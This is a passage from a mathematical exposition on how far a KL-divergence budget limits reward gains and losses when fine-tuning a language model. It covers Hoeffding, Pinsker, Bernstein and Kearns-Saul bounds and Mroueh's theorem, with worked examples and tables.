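Knowing the structure of the reward can make σ much smaller. Suppose the reward is the number of correct answers to 100 questions, and the reference policy's successes on different questions are independent. The total lies between 0 and 100, so applying Hoeffding's lemma to it directly gives σ = 50. But the variance proxies of independent quantities add, so the 100 questions contribute 1/4 each, for a total of 25, which gives σ = 5. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, this lowers the bound on the improvement from 100 correct answers to 10.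 The successes need to be independent only under the reference policy, not under the updated policy.

The same ceiling follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be in total variation. The total variation distance TV(π, π_ref) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. It equals half the sum over responses of |π(y) − π_ref(y)|. Let m be the midpoint of the reward range. Subtracting m from every reward does not change the gain, so

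G = Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y)) · (r(y) − m) ≤ (b − a)/2 · Σ_y |π(y) − π_ref(y)| = (b − a) · TV(π, π_ref)

Pinsker's inequality states that TV(π, π_ref) ≤ √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2), and substituting it gives (b − a)√(ε/2) again. The bounds agree because Pinsker's inequality can be derived from Hoeffding's lemma. Boucheron and colleagues do this with a reward of 1 for responses that π makes more likely and 0 for the rest. This reward has range 1, and its gain is exactly the total variation distance. Mark Pinsker's 1964 version had a worse constant, and Imre Csiszár proved the inequality with the best constant in 1967.

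When the updated policy is known, bounding its gain directly by total variation distance gives a tighter limit than going on to bound that distance by the KL divergence. In the three-response example, the split policy's total variation distance from the reference is 0.4, which limits its gain to 0.8. Its divergence of 0.714 nats limits the gain only to 1.195. The actual gain is 0.5.

Mroueh also derives a bound for bounded rewards from Pinsker's inequality, with the largest absolute reward in place of σ. This version is looser whenever the range is not centred on zero. For rewards from 0 to 2 it gives σ = 2, although subtracting 1 from every reward would reduce σ to 1 and leave the gain unchanged. Mroueh objects to this approach mainly because reward models usually end in a linear layer, which has no built-in maximum. If responses have a maximum length, a given model does have a highest score,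 because there are only finitely many responses. But nobody can search them all, and a range set by a few unusual responses would make the bound too high to be useful.

### Exponential tails

Some rewards have an upper tail that falls exponentially, more slowly than a normal distribution's. For these ψ(t) is finite only up to some value of t, so no quadratic can stay above it everywhere. A reward is sub-gamma on its upper tail, with variance factor v and scale c, if

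ψ(t) ≤ vt² / (2(1 − ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c

When c = 0 this is the sub-Gaussian condition for positive t. The larger c is, the sooner the bound becomes infinite. To find the ceiling we minimise

ε/t + vt / (2(1 − ct))

The substitution s = t/(1 − ct) makes this easy. It gives 1/t = 1/s + c, so the expression becomes ε/s + vs/2 + cε. The first two terms are those of the sub-Gaussian case, with their minimum at s = √(2ε/v), and the third does not depend on s. The result is

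G ≤ √(2vε) + cε

The corresponding tilt strength is t = √(2ε)/(√v + c√(2ε)), which is always below 1/c. The square-root term is larger for budgets under 2v/c², and the linear term is larger beyond that.

The name comes from the gamma distribution, which includes the exponential distribution as a special case. If the reference rewards are exponentially distributed with mean 1, then v and c are both 1, and on the exact frontier a gain of g requires a KL divergence of g − log(1 + g) nats. The table compares this frontier with the one for a normal reward with the same standard deviation.

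| Budget ε, in nats | Largest gain, normal reward | Largest gain, exponential reward | Sub-gamma ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.51 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 10.44 | 12 |
| 32 | 8 | 35.60 | 40 |

A simple policy shows why the gain can grow linearly with the divergence. Let π sample from the reference and keep only responses with a reward above x. If the reward is exponential with mean 1, a fraction e^(−x) of responses pass, so the divergence is x nats. The excess over any threshold is also exponential with mean 1, so the responses that pass have an average reward of x + 1. The gain is therefore x, or one unit of reward per nat at any budget. With a normal reward, each additional nat brings a smaller gain, because the threshold for keeping a fraction p of responses grows only like √(2 log(1/p)).

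The slope of the frontier, 1/t, leads to the same conclusion. For the exponential reward, t must stay below 1, so each further nat can always add more than one unit of reward. For a normal reward, t can grow without limit, and the slope falls towards zero.

Another common way to describe exponential tails is to require the quadratic bound ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2 only up to some t₀. If the sub-Gaussian minimiser √(2ε)/σ is at most t₀, the ceiling is still σ√(2ε). For larger budgets the best allowed choice is t₀ itself, which gives

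G ≤ ε/t₀ + σ²t₀/2

This too is a square root for small budgets and a straight line for large ones.

### Bernstein's condition

Sergei Bernstein's condition makes it possible to check for a sub-gamma tail without computing ψ. In the form that Boucheron and colleagues use, with X = r − r̄, it requires the average of X² under π_ref to be at most v, and for every whole number q from 3 upwards

average of (X₊)^q ≤ (q!/2) · v · c^(q−2)

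Here X₊ is X when X is positive and 0 otherwise. The factorial makes the condition fit exponential tails, because q! is the q-th moment of an exponential variable with mean 1.

To see why the condition suffices, note that log u ≤ u − 1, so ψ(t) is at most the average of exp(tX) − 1 − tX. For negative X that quantity is at most t²X²/2. For positive X it is the series t²X²/2 + t³X³/3! + …, and the condition cancels each factorial. What remains is

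(v/2) · (t² + ct³ + c²t⁴ + …) = vt² / (2(1 − ct))

The higher moments in the condition depend only on the positive values of X. A reward with a maximum and finite variance therefore satisfies the condition, even if its lower tail is long. If no reward exceeds the mean by more than b, the condition holds with v equal to the variance and c = b/3.

This version can be much tighter than Hoeffding's lemma when high rewards are rare. For the same right-or-wrong reward and a reference policy that succeeds 1% of the time, the variance is only 0.0099, but Hoeffding's lemma uses a variance proxy of 0.25 because the reward has a range of 1. The table gives the smallest divergence, in nats, that each bound requires for a given success rate. It includes George Bennett's sharper 1962 bound, which also uses only the variance and the largest excess over the mean: ψ(t) ≤ (v/b²)(e^(bt) − 1 − bt).

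| Success rate | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Bennett | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.123 | 0.142 | 0.144 |
| 0.50 | 0.480 | 1.048 | 1.481 | 1.614 |
| 0.90 | 1.584 | 2.082 | 3.192 | 3.821 |

For an increase from 1% to 10%, Hoeffding's lemma gives about a ninth of the KL divergence actually required, while Bennett's bound is within 2% of it. Knowing the variance makes the bound much tighter here, and developers can estimate a variance from far fewer samples than they would need to estimate ψ at large t.

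### How far the reward can fall

Nothing in the argument requires π to be an attempt to raise r. Applying it to −r limits the loss:

r̄ − E_π[r] ≤ inf over t > 0 of (ε + ψ(−t)) / t

The bound on the gain depends on ψ at positive t, where high rewards dominate, and the bound on the loss depends on ψ at negative t, where low rewards dominate. A sub-Gaussian reward satisfies the quadratic bound for both signs of t, so its average cannot rise or fall by more than σ√(2ε). The same holds for a reward bounded in [a, b], with σ = (b − a)/2.

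For other rewards, the limits on gains and losses differ. Boucheron and colleagues show that a gamma-distributed reward has a sub-gamma upper tail and a sub-Gaussian lower tail, so its average can rise by at most √(2vε) + cε and fall by at most √(2vε). With the exponential reward of mean 1, a budget of 0.1 nats allows a rise of 0.52 and a fall of 0.38. An exercise in their book shows that if the reward is never negative and its square has a finite average M, then ψ(−t) ≤ Mt²/2. The loss is then at most √(2Mε), even for a heavy-tailed reward whose possible gain is unbounded.

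Limits on losses matter because an update that raises one score may lower another. The bounds apply to any quantity that depends on the prompt and response, including ones that played no part in training. For example, an update of 0.02 nats can change the share of responses that are harmful by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. At 6 nats, the bound for bounded rewards allows any change, but the exact formula for binary rewards still limits how common a rare behaviour can become. A kind of response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts can reach a frequency of at most about 48%. This guarantee is weak, and it is weaker for behaviours that were more common under the reference policy.

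Exchanging the two policies gives another upper bound. The gain from π_ref to π is also the loss from π to π_ref, so if the reward is sub-Gaussian under π with variance proxy σ_π², the gain is at most σ_π√(2·KL(π_ref‖π)). Mroueh takes the smaller of this bound and the usual one. For the spread policy, the reversed divergence is 0.220 nats, and with σ_π = 1 the bound is 0.66 instead of 0.69. This improvement requires knowing the tails of the reward under π as well as under π_ref.

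### Where the method came from

Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan developed their formula in the 1970s as part of the theory of large deviations, which deals with the probabilities of rare events. The bounds on ψ came from separate work by Bernstein, Bennett and Hoeffding on how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to be from its mean.

The two lines met in transportation inequalities. The transportation distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. By a classical duality, it equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. So if σ√(2·KL) bounds the change in every such average, it also bounds the transportation distance. In the 1990s Katalin Marton, and later Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich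 Götze, used this connection to study how tightly functions of many random variables concentrate around their means. The equivalence in Boucheron and colleagues' book, which they call a transportation lemma, is a single-function version of Bobkov and Götze's result.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, applied the same inequality to statistics. An analyst computes m estimates from a dataset and then chooses one to report. Each estimate is right on average, but the reported one may be biased, because the analyst tends to pick estimates that are large by chance. Russo and Zou prove that if every estimate is sub-Gaussian with the same σ, the average bias is at most σ√(2I). I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the estimates, and it measures how much the choice depends on them.

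For each estimate, its distribution when the analyst selects it corresponds to the policy π, and its ordinary distribution corresponds to π_ref. The square-root bound limits the difference between the two means. We then average these bounds over which estimate the analyst selects. Because the square root is concave, this gives a bound with the mutual information in place of the separate divergences.

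If the analyst decides in advance what to report, the information I and the bias are both zero. Under any selection rule, the information is at most log m, so for the 2,000 genes in one of the paper's examples, the bias is at most 3.9σ. When the estimates are independent normal variables and the analyst reports the largest, the bias approaches σ√(2 log m) as m grows. If the analyst instead picks at random from the top m₀, the bias is at most σ√(2 log(m/m₀)). Best-of-n sampling is a similar problem, in which the estimates are the rewards of n responses.

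An appendix to the paper extends the result to sub-exponential estimates. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) argues that measurements in natural language processing and online recommendation often have longer tails than either condition allows, so it replaces mutual information with other dependence measures that suit such tails.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) uses the inequality to bound the difference between the best total reward of an agent that knows its environment and that of an agent that must learn from experience. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the difference is at most the sum, over time steps, of the average of σ√(2·KL). The divergence at each step is between the distribution of outcomes and states for the informed agent and the distribution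 that the learner's history predicts. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma reduces each term to √(KL/2). The paper also gives a version with total variation in place of the square root, which is tighter by Pinsker's inequality.

### Mroueh's theorem for language models

Mroueh's central result assumes that the reward of responses from π_ref is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ². For every policy π with a finite divergence from π_ref, it then states

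|E_π[r] − E_ref[r]| ≤ σ√(2·KL(π‖π_ref))

If the reward is sub-gamma on both tails, with variance factor σ² and scale c, the right-hand side has the extra term c·KL(π‖π_ref). Mroueh presents both bounds as applications of the transportation lemma and also proves the sub-Gaussian one directly, by the minimisation above. The sub-Gaussian bound implies that the best policy within a KL budget of ε improves expected reward by between 0 and σ√(2ε). The same upper bound holds for best-of-n sampling, with ε replaced by the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from π_ref.

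The theorem assumes that the reward has sub-Gaussian tails and does not establish this for any particular reward model. Under that assumption, as Mroueh stresses, a better algorithm cannot exceed the bound while the reward and the reference policy stay the same. Mroueh suggests that a reference model whose reward has a fatter upper tail would raise the bound. A larger σ would also raise it, without changing the type of tail.

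In the proof, Mroueh fixes a prompt, applies the inequality to its responses, averages over prompts and only then chooses t. The tail condition must therefore hold for each prompt, and the proof uses one σ for all of them. The averaged frontier allows a small refinement when the variance proxy σ_x² depends on the prompt x. The average of ψ_x(t) is then at most t²/2 times the average of σ_x², so the ceiling holds with that average in place of the largest σ_x². Suppose σ_x is 1 for half the prompts and 0 for the other half, because every response to those prompts earns the same reward. The ceiling is then √ε, compared with √(2ε) if σ = 1 is used for every prompt.

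Another theorem bounds the gain measured from m sampled responses under the tilted policy with t above 1. The measured gain exceeds σ√(2·KL) by at most a set margin, except with a small probability that shrinks as m grows. Part of the margin does not shrink with m. This part is 1/t times the difference between KL and a Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives large probability ratios more weight. It must come from the method of proof, because with enough samples the measured gain approaches the true gain, which is at most σ√(2·KL).

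Mroueh later revised the paper with Apoorva Nitsure, keeping the sub-Gaussian condition. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the revised version in 2025.

### An adversary with a KL budget

In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the KL budget limits an imagined adversary. An agent trains in a simulator that is only roughly correct. For each state and action, the simulator has a distribution P₀ over the next state, and the real distribution P may be anything with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ ε. The adversary chooses P to minimize the average value of the next state, and the designer wants a policy that does well in this worst case. The adversary's problem is to find how far an average can fall, with P₀ as the reference and the value of the next state as the reward.

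Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, start from a known expansion for small ε. Let V be the value of the next state, and let E₀ and Var₀ denote its mean and variance under P₀. Then

worst-case average of V = E₀[V] − √(2ε·Var₀(V)) + a term of order ε

The correction is the square-root formula with the standard deviation in place of σ. This approximation is justified for small budgets, because the best t is then also small and ψ depends mainly on the variance when t is small, but it is not a guaranteed bound. Suppose the next state is worth 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the three-response example, and the adversary has a KL budget of 0.01 nats. The approximation gives a worst-case average of 0.405, and the exact value is 0.407. Hoeffding's lemma guarantees only that the average is at least 0.359.

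The approximation takes much less computation than the exact method, in which the agent must solve the adversary's problem for every state and action at each update. Wang and Zhang replace that problem with a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value. Their algorithm keeps running estimates of the mean and mean square of that value and can update both from a single simulated transition.

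Wang and Zhang prove that repeated updates converge to a unique solution if γ(1 + √(2ε)) < 1, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, the budget ε must be below about 0.006 nats, which is far smaller than the budgets in language-model training. Under this condition, the solution differs from the exact robust values by at most ε·γ/(1 − γ) times the spread between its highest and lowest values. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.005, that is 4.5% of the spread. They attribute the limit on ε to worst-case analysis and report that the method can work with much larger budgets.

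## When the bounds are tight

How close a policy can come to the bound σ√(2ε) depends on the reward, and "tight" can mean three things. It can mean that the frontier equals the bound at every budget, as it does for a normally distributed reward. It can mean that the frontier equals the bound at one budget and lies below it at all others, which is typical of right-or-wrong rewards. Or it can mean that σ is the smallest constant that keeps the bound valid at all budgets, even if no policy comes near the bound at the budget a developer plans to use.

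### Where the slack comes from

A simplified bound replaces ψ with a larger function φ and uses the t that minimises (ε + φ(t))/t. Fix that t and take any policy π within the budget. Since t·G = KL(π‖π_ref) + ψ(t) − KL(π‖π_t), the shortfall is

ceiling − G = [ (ε − KL(π‖π_ref)) + (φ(t) − ψ(t)) + KL(π‖π_t) ] / t

Because none of the three terms can be negative, the gain reaches the upper bound only if the policy uses its whole KL budget, φ equals ψ at the optimal t, and π is the tilted policy π_t.

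In the three-response example, the spread policy gains 0.5 at 0.237 nats. With σ = 1, the ceiling and the optimal t are both 0.688. The gap between the quadratic and ψ accounts for 0.167 of the 0.188 shortfall, and the distance between the spread policy and π_t accounts for the other 0.021. The spread policy is very nearly a tilted one, but its tilt strength is about 0.9, and the quadratic gives a t that is too small.

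The simplified ceiling is exact at the budgets that correspond to positive values of t where φ, the upper bound on ψ, touches ψ. Because φ never drops below ψ, the two curves have the same slope at such a t. The divergence of π_t, which is t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t), therefore equals t·φ′(t) − φ(t), the budget for which t minimises the simplified ceiling.

### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the reward under π_ref is normal with mean m and variance σ². Tilting multiplies its density by exp(t·x), and completing the square in the exponent gives

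−(x − m)²/(2σ²) + t·x = −(x − m − tσ²)²/(2σ²) + constant

If the original reward is normal with variance σ², the tilted reward is also normal, with the same variance and a mean higher by tσ². The gain is therefore tσ², and the divergence is t²σ²/2. Setting the divergence equal to the budget ε gives G = σ√(2ε) for every ε.

Only a normally distributed reward attains the bound at every budget, because equality at every budget forces ψ(t) = σ²t²/2 for all positive t, and only a normal distribution has that cumulant generating function. Monteiro Paes and colleagues credit Mroueh and Nitsure with the equality result for a reward that is normal with the same variance under both policies and gives every response a different score. The different scores ensure that the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions. The tilted policy doesn't need this condition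 for the divergences to be equal, because tilting multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor.

A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its reward is never exactly normal. The normal formula may still be accurate over the KL budgets that matter, but this is hard to check. At 8 nats, the best policy's average reward is four standard deviations above the reference mean. Under a normal distribution, about one reference response in 32,000 scores that high, so a histogram of a thousand responses can look normal and still give no information about that region.

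### Small budgets and skewness

For small budgets, a few moments of the reward determine the frontier. Write Var for the variance and κ₃ for the third cumulant, which is the average of (r − r̄)³ under π_ref. For small t,

ψ(t) = Var·t²/2 + κ₃·t³/6 + smaller terms

The gain ψ′(t) is then Var·t + κ₃·t²/2, and the divergence t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t) is Var·t²/2 + κ₃·t³/3. To solve for t, let s = √(2ε/Var), the value it would have without the cubic term. The correction is t = s − κ₃s²/(3·Var), and putting it into the gain leaves Var·s + κ₃s²/6, or

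G = √(2·Var·ε) + (κ₃/(3·Var))·ε + terms of order ε^(3/2)

The square-root term is the formula for a normal distribution, with the reward's actual variance. The next term has the same sign as the skewness. If the reward has a long upper tail, tilting raises the mean reward more than it would for a normal distribution with the same variance, so the frontier starts out above √(2·Var·ε). With a long lower tail, it starts out below. If κ₃ is zero, the sign of the following term depends on the fourth cumulant, which is positive when extreme rewards in both directions are more common than under a normal distribution.

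Wang and Zhang use an expansion from a theorem by Lam for their adversary. It stops after the square-root term, and most of its error comes from omitting the next term, which depends on skewness. In the three-response example, Var = 0.45 and κ₃ = 0.3, so a budget of 0.01 nats allows a rise of 0.095 + 0.002 = 0.097. For a fall, the skewness term changes sign, and the limit is 0.095 − 0.002 = 0.093. The worst-case average is then 0.407, which matches the exact value to three decimals, while the square-root term alone gives 0.405.

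For a reward of 1 or 0 with success rate p, the expansion is √(2p(1 − p)ε) + (1 − 2p)ε/3. How small the budget ε must be for the expansion to be accurate depends strongly on p. At p = 0.01, the two terms are equal at 0.19 nats, so the expansion is useful only well below that. At 1.614 nats, the expansion gives an improvement of 0.71, but the exact maximum is 0.49.

### The smallest σ that works at every budget

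Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, write the smallest variance proxy as

σ² = max over t of 2ψ(t)/t²

This ratio tends to the variance as t → 0. For a bounded reward it tends to zero as t → ±∞, so it has a maximum at some finite t. If the maximum is at a positive t, the quadratic touches ψ there, and the frontier reaches the bound at one positive budget. If the maximum is at t = 0, the frontier approaches the bound only as the budget shrinks to zero.

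At a maximum away from zero, the derivative vanishes, which Arbel and colleagues write as t·ψ′(t) = 2ψ(t). For a tilted policy, KL(π_t‖π_ref) is t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t) and KL(π_ref‖π_t) is ψ(t), so the condition holds exactly when the two divergences are equal. With a normal reward, they are equal and the bound is exact at every t.

In the three-response example, equality holds at t = log 6. Tilting by this amount reverses the reference probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The gain is exactly 1 and the divergence is ½·log 6 = 0.896 nats, so the best σ² is G²/(2·KL) = 1/log 6 = 0.558. The best σ is therefore 0.747, which lies between the standard deviation, 0.67, and half the range, 1. With this σ, the ceiling at the spread policy's divergence is 0.514, just above that policy's gain of 0.5.

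For some rewards, which Arbel and colleagues call strictly sub-Gaussian, the best proxy equals the variance. As the small-budget expansion suggests, this requires κ₃ = 0 and a fourth cumulant that is zero or negative. Otherwise, at some small budget, the frontier would rise above √(2·Var·ε) or the limit on losses would fail. A reward distributed uniformly on [a, b] is strictly sub-Gaussian with variance (b − a)²/12, so its gain is at most (b − a)√(ε/6), which is lower than the general range bound by a factor of √3. One example is a response's percentile rank among reference responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1 nat, the range bound allows the average rank to rise by 0.707 and the uniform bound allows 0.408, while the exact maximum is 0.365.

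Symmetry is neither sufficient nor necessary for the best proxy to equal the variance. Suppose 80% of reference responses score 0, 10% score 1 and 10% score −1. The variance is 0.2, but the best proxy is about 0.231, because the many ties at 0 make the variance small relative to the extreme scores. Arbel and colleagues construct an asymmetric three-valued distribution whose best proxy equals its variance.

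### The Kearns-Saul constant

For a right-or-wrong reward the best proxy has a closed form. At t = 2·log((1 − p)/p), tilting changes the odds of success from p/(1 − p) to (1 − p)/p, so the success rate goes from p to 1 − p. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds*, describe this as the tilt exchanging the two probabilities. After the exchange the two divergences are equal by symmetry, which is the condition above. The gain and divergence are

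G = 1 − 2p  and  KL = (1 − 2p)·log((1 − p)/p)

and therefore

σ² = G²/(2·KL) = (1 − 2p) / (2·log((1 − p)/p))

At p = ½ the formula gives 0/0, but its limit is ¼. With this σ, the square-root bound is exact for only one positive gain, the one that raises the success rate to 1 − p.

Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul stated the inequality behind this constant in 1998 for use in approximate probabilistic inference, but only sketched a proof. Full proofs came much later. Schlemm's *The Kearns–Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions* (2014) proves the inequality directly, and *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) obtains the constant as a limiting case of the beta distribution. The hard part is showing that 2ψ(t)/t² has only one peak, which makes the exchange point the true maximum. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif credit Schlemm with this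 step, and Arbel and colleagues also prove it.

The table applies several formulas to a reference policy that succeeds 1% of the time. The budgets in the first three rows are exactly the minimum KL divergences needed to reach success rates of 10%, 50% and 99%. Bennett's bound uses the reward's variance and its largest excess over the mean.

| Budget, in nats | Exact largest gain | Bennett | Best variance proxy (σ = 0.327) | Range bound (σ = 0.5) | Standard deviation as σ (0.099) |
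|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1445 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.176 | 0.269 | 0.053 |
| 1.614 | 0.490 | 0.524 | 0.587 | 0.898 | 0.179 |
| 4.503 | 0.980 | 1.170 | 0.980 | 1.501 | 0.299 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 2.231 | 1.460 | 2.236 | 0.445 |

The standard-deviation formula in the last column is not an upper bound, because it stays below the true maximum gain until the budget reaches 49.5 nats. At 1.614 nats, it gives 0.179, while the tilted policy gains 0.49.

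The best variance proxy gives the tightest square-root bound, but Bennett's bound is much closer to the frontier at small budgets. Bennett's bound is exact at every budget for a suitably scaled Poisson reward, and a single rare success behaves much like a Poisson count as long as its probability stays small. Since all the valid bounds hold at once, a developer can compute several and use the lowest.

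A developer who will never exceed some budget can also use a smaller σ. Along the frontier, the ratio G²/(2·KL) rises with t as long as KL(π_t‖π_ref) is larger than KL(π_ref‖π_t), which for p = 0.01 holds up to 4.503 nats. A bound that covers only budgets up to 1.614 nats therefore needs σ = 0.273, and it is exact at 1.614 nats. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif prove a similar result for ψ itself. If a limited range of t ends before the exchange point, the largest t in that range determines the constant.

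When the success rate p is above one half, the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is a valid choice of σ for gains. The second derivative ψ″(t) is the variance under the tilted policy, q(1 − q), which shrinks as q rises from p towards 1. So ψ(t) ≤ p(1 − p)t²/2 for every positive t, and G ≤ √(2p(1 − p)ε). At p = 0.9 this lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.3. The same formula does not bound losses, because the variance grows as the success rate falls towards one half.

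### Where the gain stops growing

For a bounded reward whose top score has probability p under π_ref, the frontier is flat beyond log(1/p) nats, but the square-root bound keeps rising. In the three-response example, the gain reaches its maximum of 1.5 at a budget of 2.303 nats, where the bound with σ = 1 is 2.146.

Developers often use KL budgets past this point. A budget of 6 nats is enough to guarantee success on any right-or-wrong task where the reference policy succeeds more than once in about 400 attempts. When measured reward stops following √KL and levels off, the optimiser may be at fault, or the frontier itself may have levelled off. Distinguishing these explanations requires an estimate of the frontier.

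A reward that adds up many independent parts saturates at a much larger KL budget. For the test of 100 independent questions, σ = 5 gives a ceiling of 10 extra correct answers at 2 nats. If the reference policy answers each question correctly half the time, the exact maximum is 9.97. The best policy spends only 0.02 nats on each question, so each one stays in the small-budget regime. The gain keeps growing until the total budget reaches 69 nats.

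If the reference policy instead answers each question correctly 1% of the time, σ falls to 3.27 and the ceiling at 2 nats is 6.5, while the exact maximum is about 2.6. The ceiling is loose because σ has to be valid at every budget, and the budget at which it is exact is now 450 nats. The small-budget expansion gives 1.99 + 0.65 = 2.64, which is far more accurate, but it is an estimate and not a guaranteed ceiling.

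### Exponential tails

If the reference rewards are exponential with mean 1, tilting with t below 1 gives another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1 − t). The gain is t/(1 − t), and 1 + G = 1/(1 − t). The cumulant generating function is ψ(t) = −log(1 − t) − t, so the divergence is

ε = t·G − ψ(t) = t/(1 − t) + log(1 − t) = G − log(1 + G)

For small gains, the right-hand side is close to G²/2, so the frontier is approximately √(2ε) for small ε. For large gains, the right-hand side is close to G.

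The sub-gamma ceiling √(2ε) + ε has the right leading behaviour at both small and large budgets. Between these limits it is too high by at most about 15%, and the relative error is largest at budgets between 5 and 6 nats. Much of the error at small budgets comes from the skewness term, which is (2/3)ε in the expansion but ε in the ceiling.

A different reward reaches the sub-gamma ceiling at every budget. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif, who attribute the observation to Power, describe a sum of exponentially distributed amounts, each with mean c, where the number of amounts follows a Poisson distribution with mean v/(2c²). After subtracting the mean of the sum, its cumulant generating function is exactly vt²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. A reward could take this form if a response earned a random number of bonuses of random size. No ceiling lower than √(2vε) + cε therefore holds for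 every sub-gamma reward with parameters v and c, and a tighter bound needs more information than these two parameters.

### The bound implies the tail condition

The converse in Boucheron and colleagues' book implies that if G ≤ σ√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)) for every policy π, then ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2 for every positive t. The proof applies the bound to the tilted policy π_t, for which t·G − KL is exactly ψ(t). If ψ(t) might be infinite, the proof instead tilts by the smaller of r and a cap M. The same steps bound the cumulant generating function of the capped reward, and raising M to infinity gives the result for r. If the bound also holds for losses, the argument covers negative t, so the reward is sub-Gaussian on both sides with the same σ.

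Bobkov and Götze's theorem extends this equivalence to all rewards that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between responses. These rewards are all sub-Gaussian under π_ref with proxy σ² exactly when the transportation distance between π and π_ref is at most σ√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)) for every π. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) proves both directions and uses tilting as above to get from the transportation bound back to the tails. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) adapts the argument to inequalities linear in the divergence, which is the form a ceiling takes when t is fixed.

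If all distinct responses are at distance 1 from each other, the family consists of all rewards with a range of at most 1, and the transportation distance is the total variation distance. By the theorem, Pinsker's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma are then equivalent. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities* applies the same argument to a sharper, p-dependent form of Pinsker's inequality and recovers the Kearns-Saul inequality as a special case.

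The converse requires the bound to hold for every policy, but experiments test only a few. The √KL growth that Gao and colleagues observed in the rewards of trained policies therefore does not show that the reward is sub-Gaussian. Those policies may have earned well below the highest reward achievable at their KL divergence, and they covered only a finite range of KL. If the bound holds for all policies with KL divergence up to ε₀ nats, the argument controls ψ(t) only for those t whose tilted policy is within that range, and the tail beyond that could have any shape.

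### Rényi bounds, and whether a policy can reach √KL

Mroueh looks for tighter bounds by using the reward's tails under the updated policy as well. The tool is the Rényi divergence of order α, for α between 0 and 1:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_y π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α)

It increases with α and tends to KL(π‖π_ref) as α approaches 1. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with proxy σ² under π_ref and σ_π² under π, Mroueh's theorem states that

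G ≤ √( 2·[(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²] · D_α(π‖π_ref)/α )

Mroueh derives this from a variational formula for the Rényi divergence, but Hölder's inequality gives a short proof. For any positive s,

Σ_y π^α · π_ref^(1−α) ≤ (E_π[exp(−(1 − α)s·r)])^α · (E_ref[exp(αs·r)])^(1−α)

because the exponential factors cancel in the product on the right. Taking logarithms, applying the two tail conditions and dividing by α(1 − α) leads to

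s·G ≤ D_α/α + (s²/2)·[(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²]

and minimising over s gives the theorem. As α approaches 1 it becomes the usual square-root bound. As α approaches 0, D_α/α tends to KL(π_ref‖π), and the result is the bound with the two policies exchanged.

The intermediate orders help most when a policy drops some responses and adds others. Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.1 to a response with reward 0 and 0.9 to one with reward 0.5. The update moves the worse response's probability to a response with reward 1 that the reference policy never gives. Both KL divergences are infinite, so neither KL bound limits the gain. At α = ½, the sum in the definition is 0.9 and D_α is 0.211. Since the reward has range 1, the theorem limits the gain to 0.459, compared with an actual gain of 0.1.

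Mroueh concludes from this theorem that the √KL bound "can not be met" and connects this with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise it. The normal case contradicts this general claim. The tilted policy then has the same variance as the reference, so σ_π = σ, and D_α = α·KL for every order α. The Rényi bound is therefore σ√(2·KL) for every α, and the gain equals it. Mroueh formally states a weaker claim, which is correct, that the Rényi bound is lower than the KL bound if D_α is below a threshold set by KL and the two variance proxies. In the normal case D_α always equals that threshold, so the condition is not met.

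The condition can hold when training changes the spread of the reward. Let the reference reward be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the updated reward is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation ½. The KL bound is 1.28, the Rényi bound at α = ½ is 1.25, and the bound with the policies exchanged is 1.18. All three exceed the actual gain of 1 because the updated policy is not a tilted one, and part of its divergence comes from narrowing the distribution. A tilted policy with the same KL divergence would gain 1.28. This difference is unrelated to Goodhart's law, since the calculation involves only one reward.

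For α below 1, the Rényi divergence D_α is never larger than KL, so every policy within a KL budget of ε also satisfies D_α ≤ ε. The largest possible gain under the Rényi limit is therefore at least as high as under the KL limit. With a normal reward, limiting D_α to ε allows the mean to rise by σ√(2ε/α), which at α = ½ is 41% more than the KL budget permits. Mroueh also suggests that limiting D_α instead of KL may lower the largest possible gain, and cites experiments in which constraints from a related family led to smaller rewards. A lower maximum cannot explain those results if both limits are the same number of nats.

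## Heavy-tailed rewards and the failure of the KL limit

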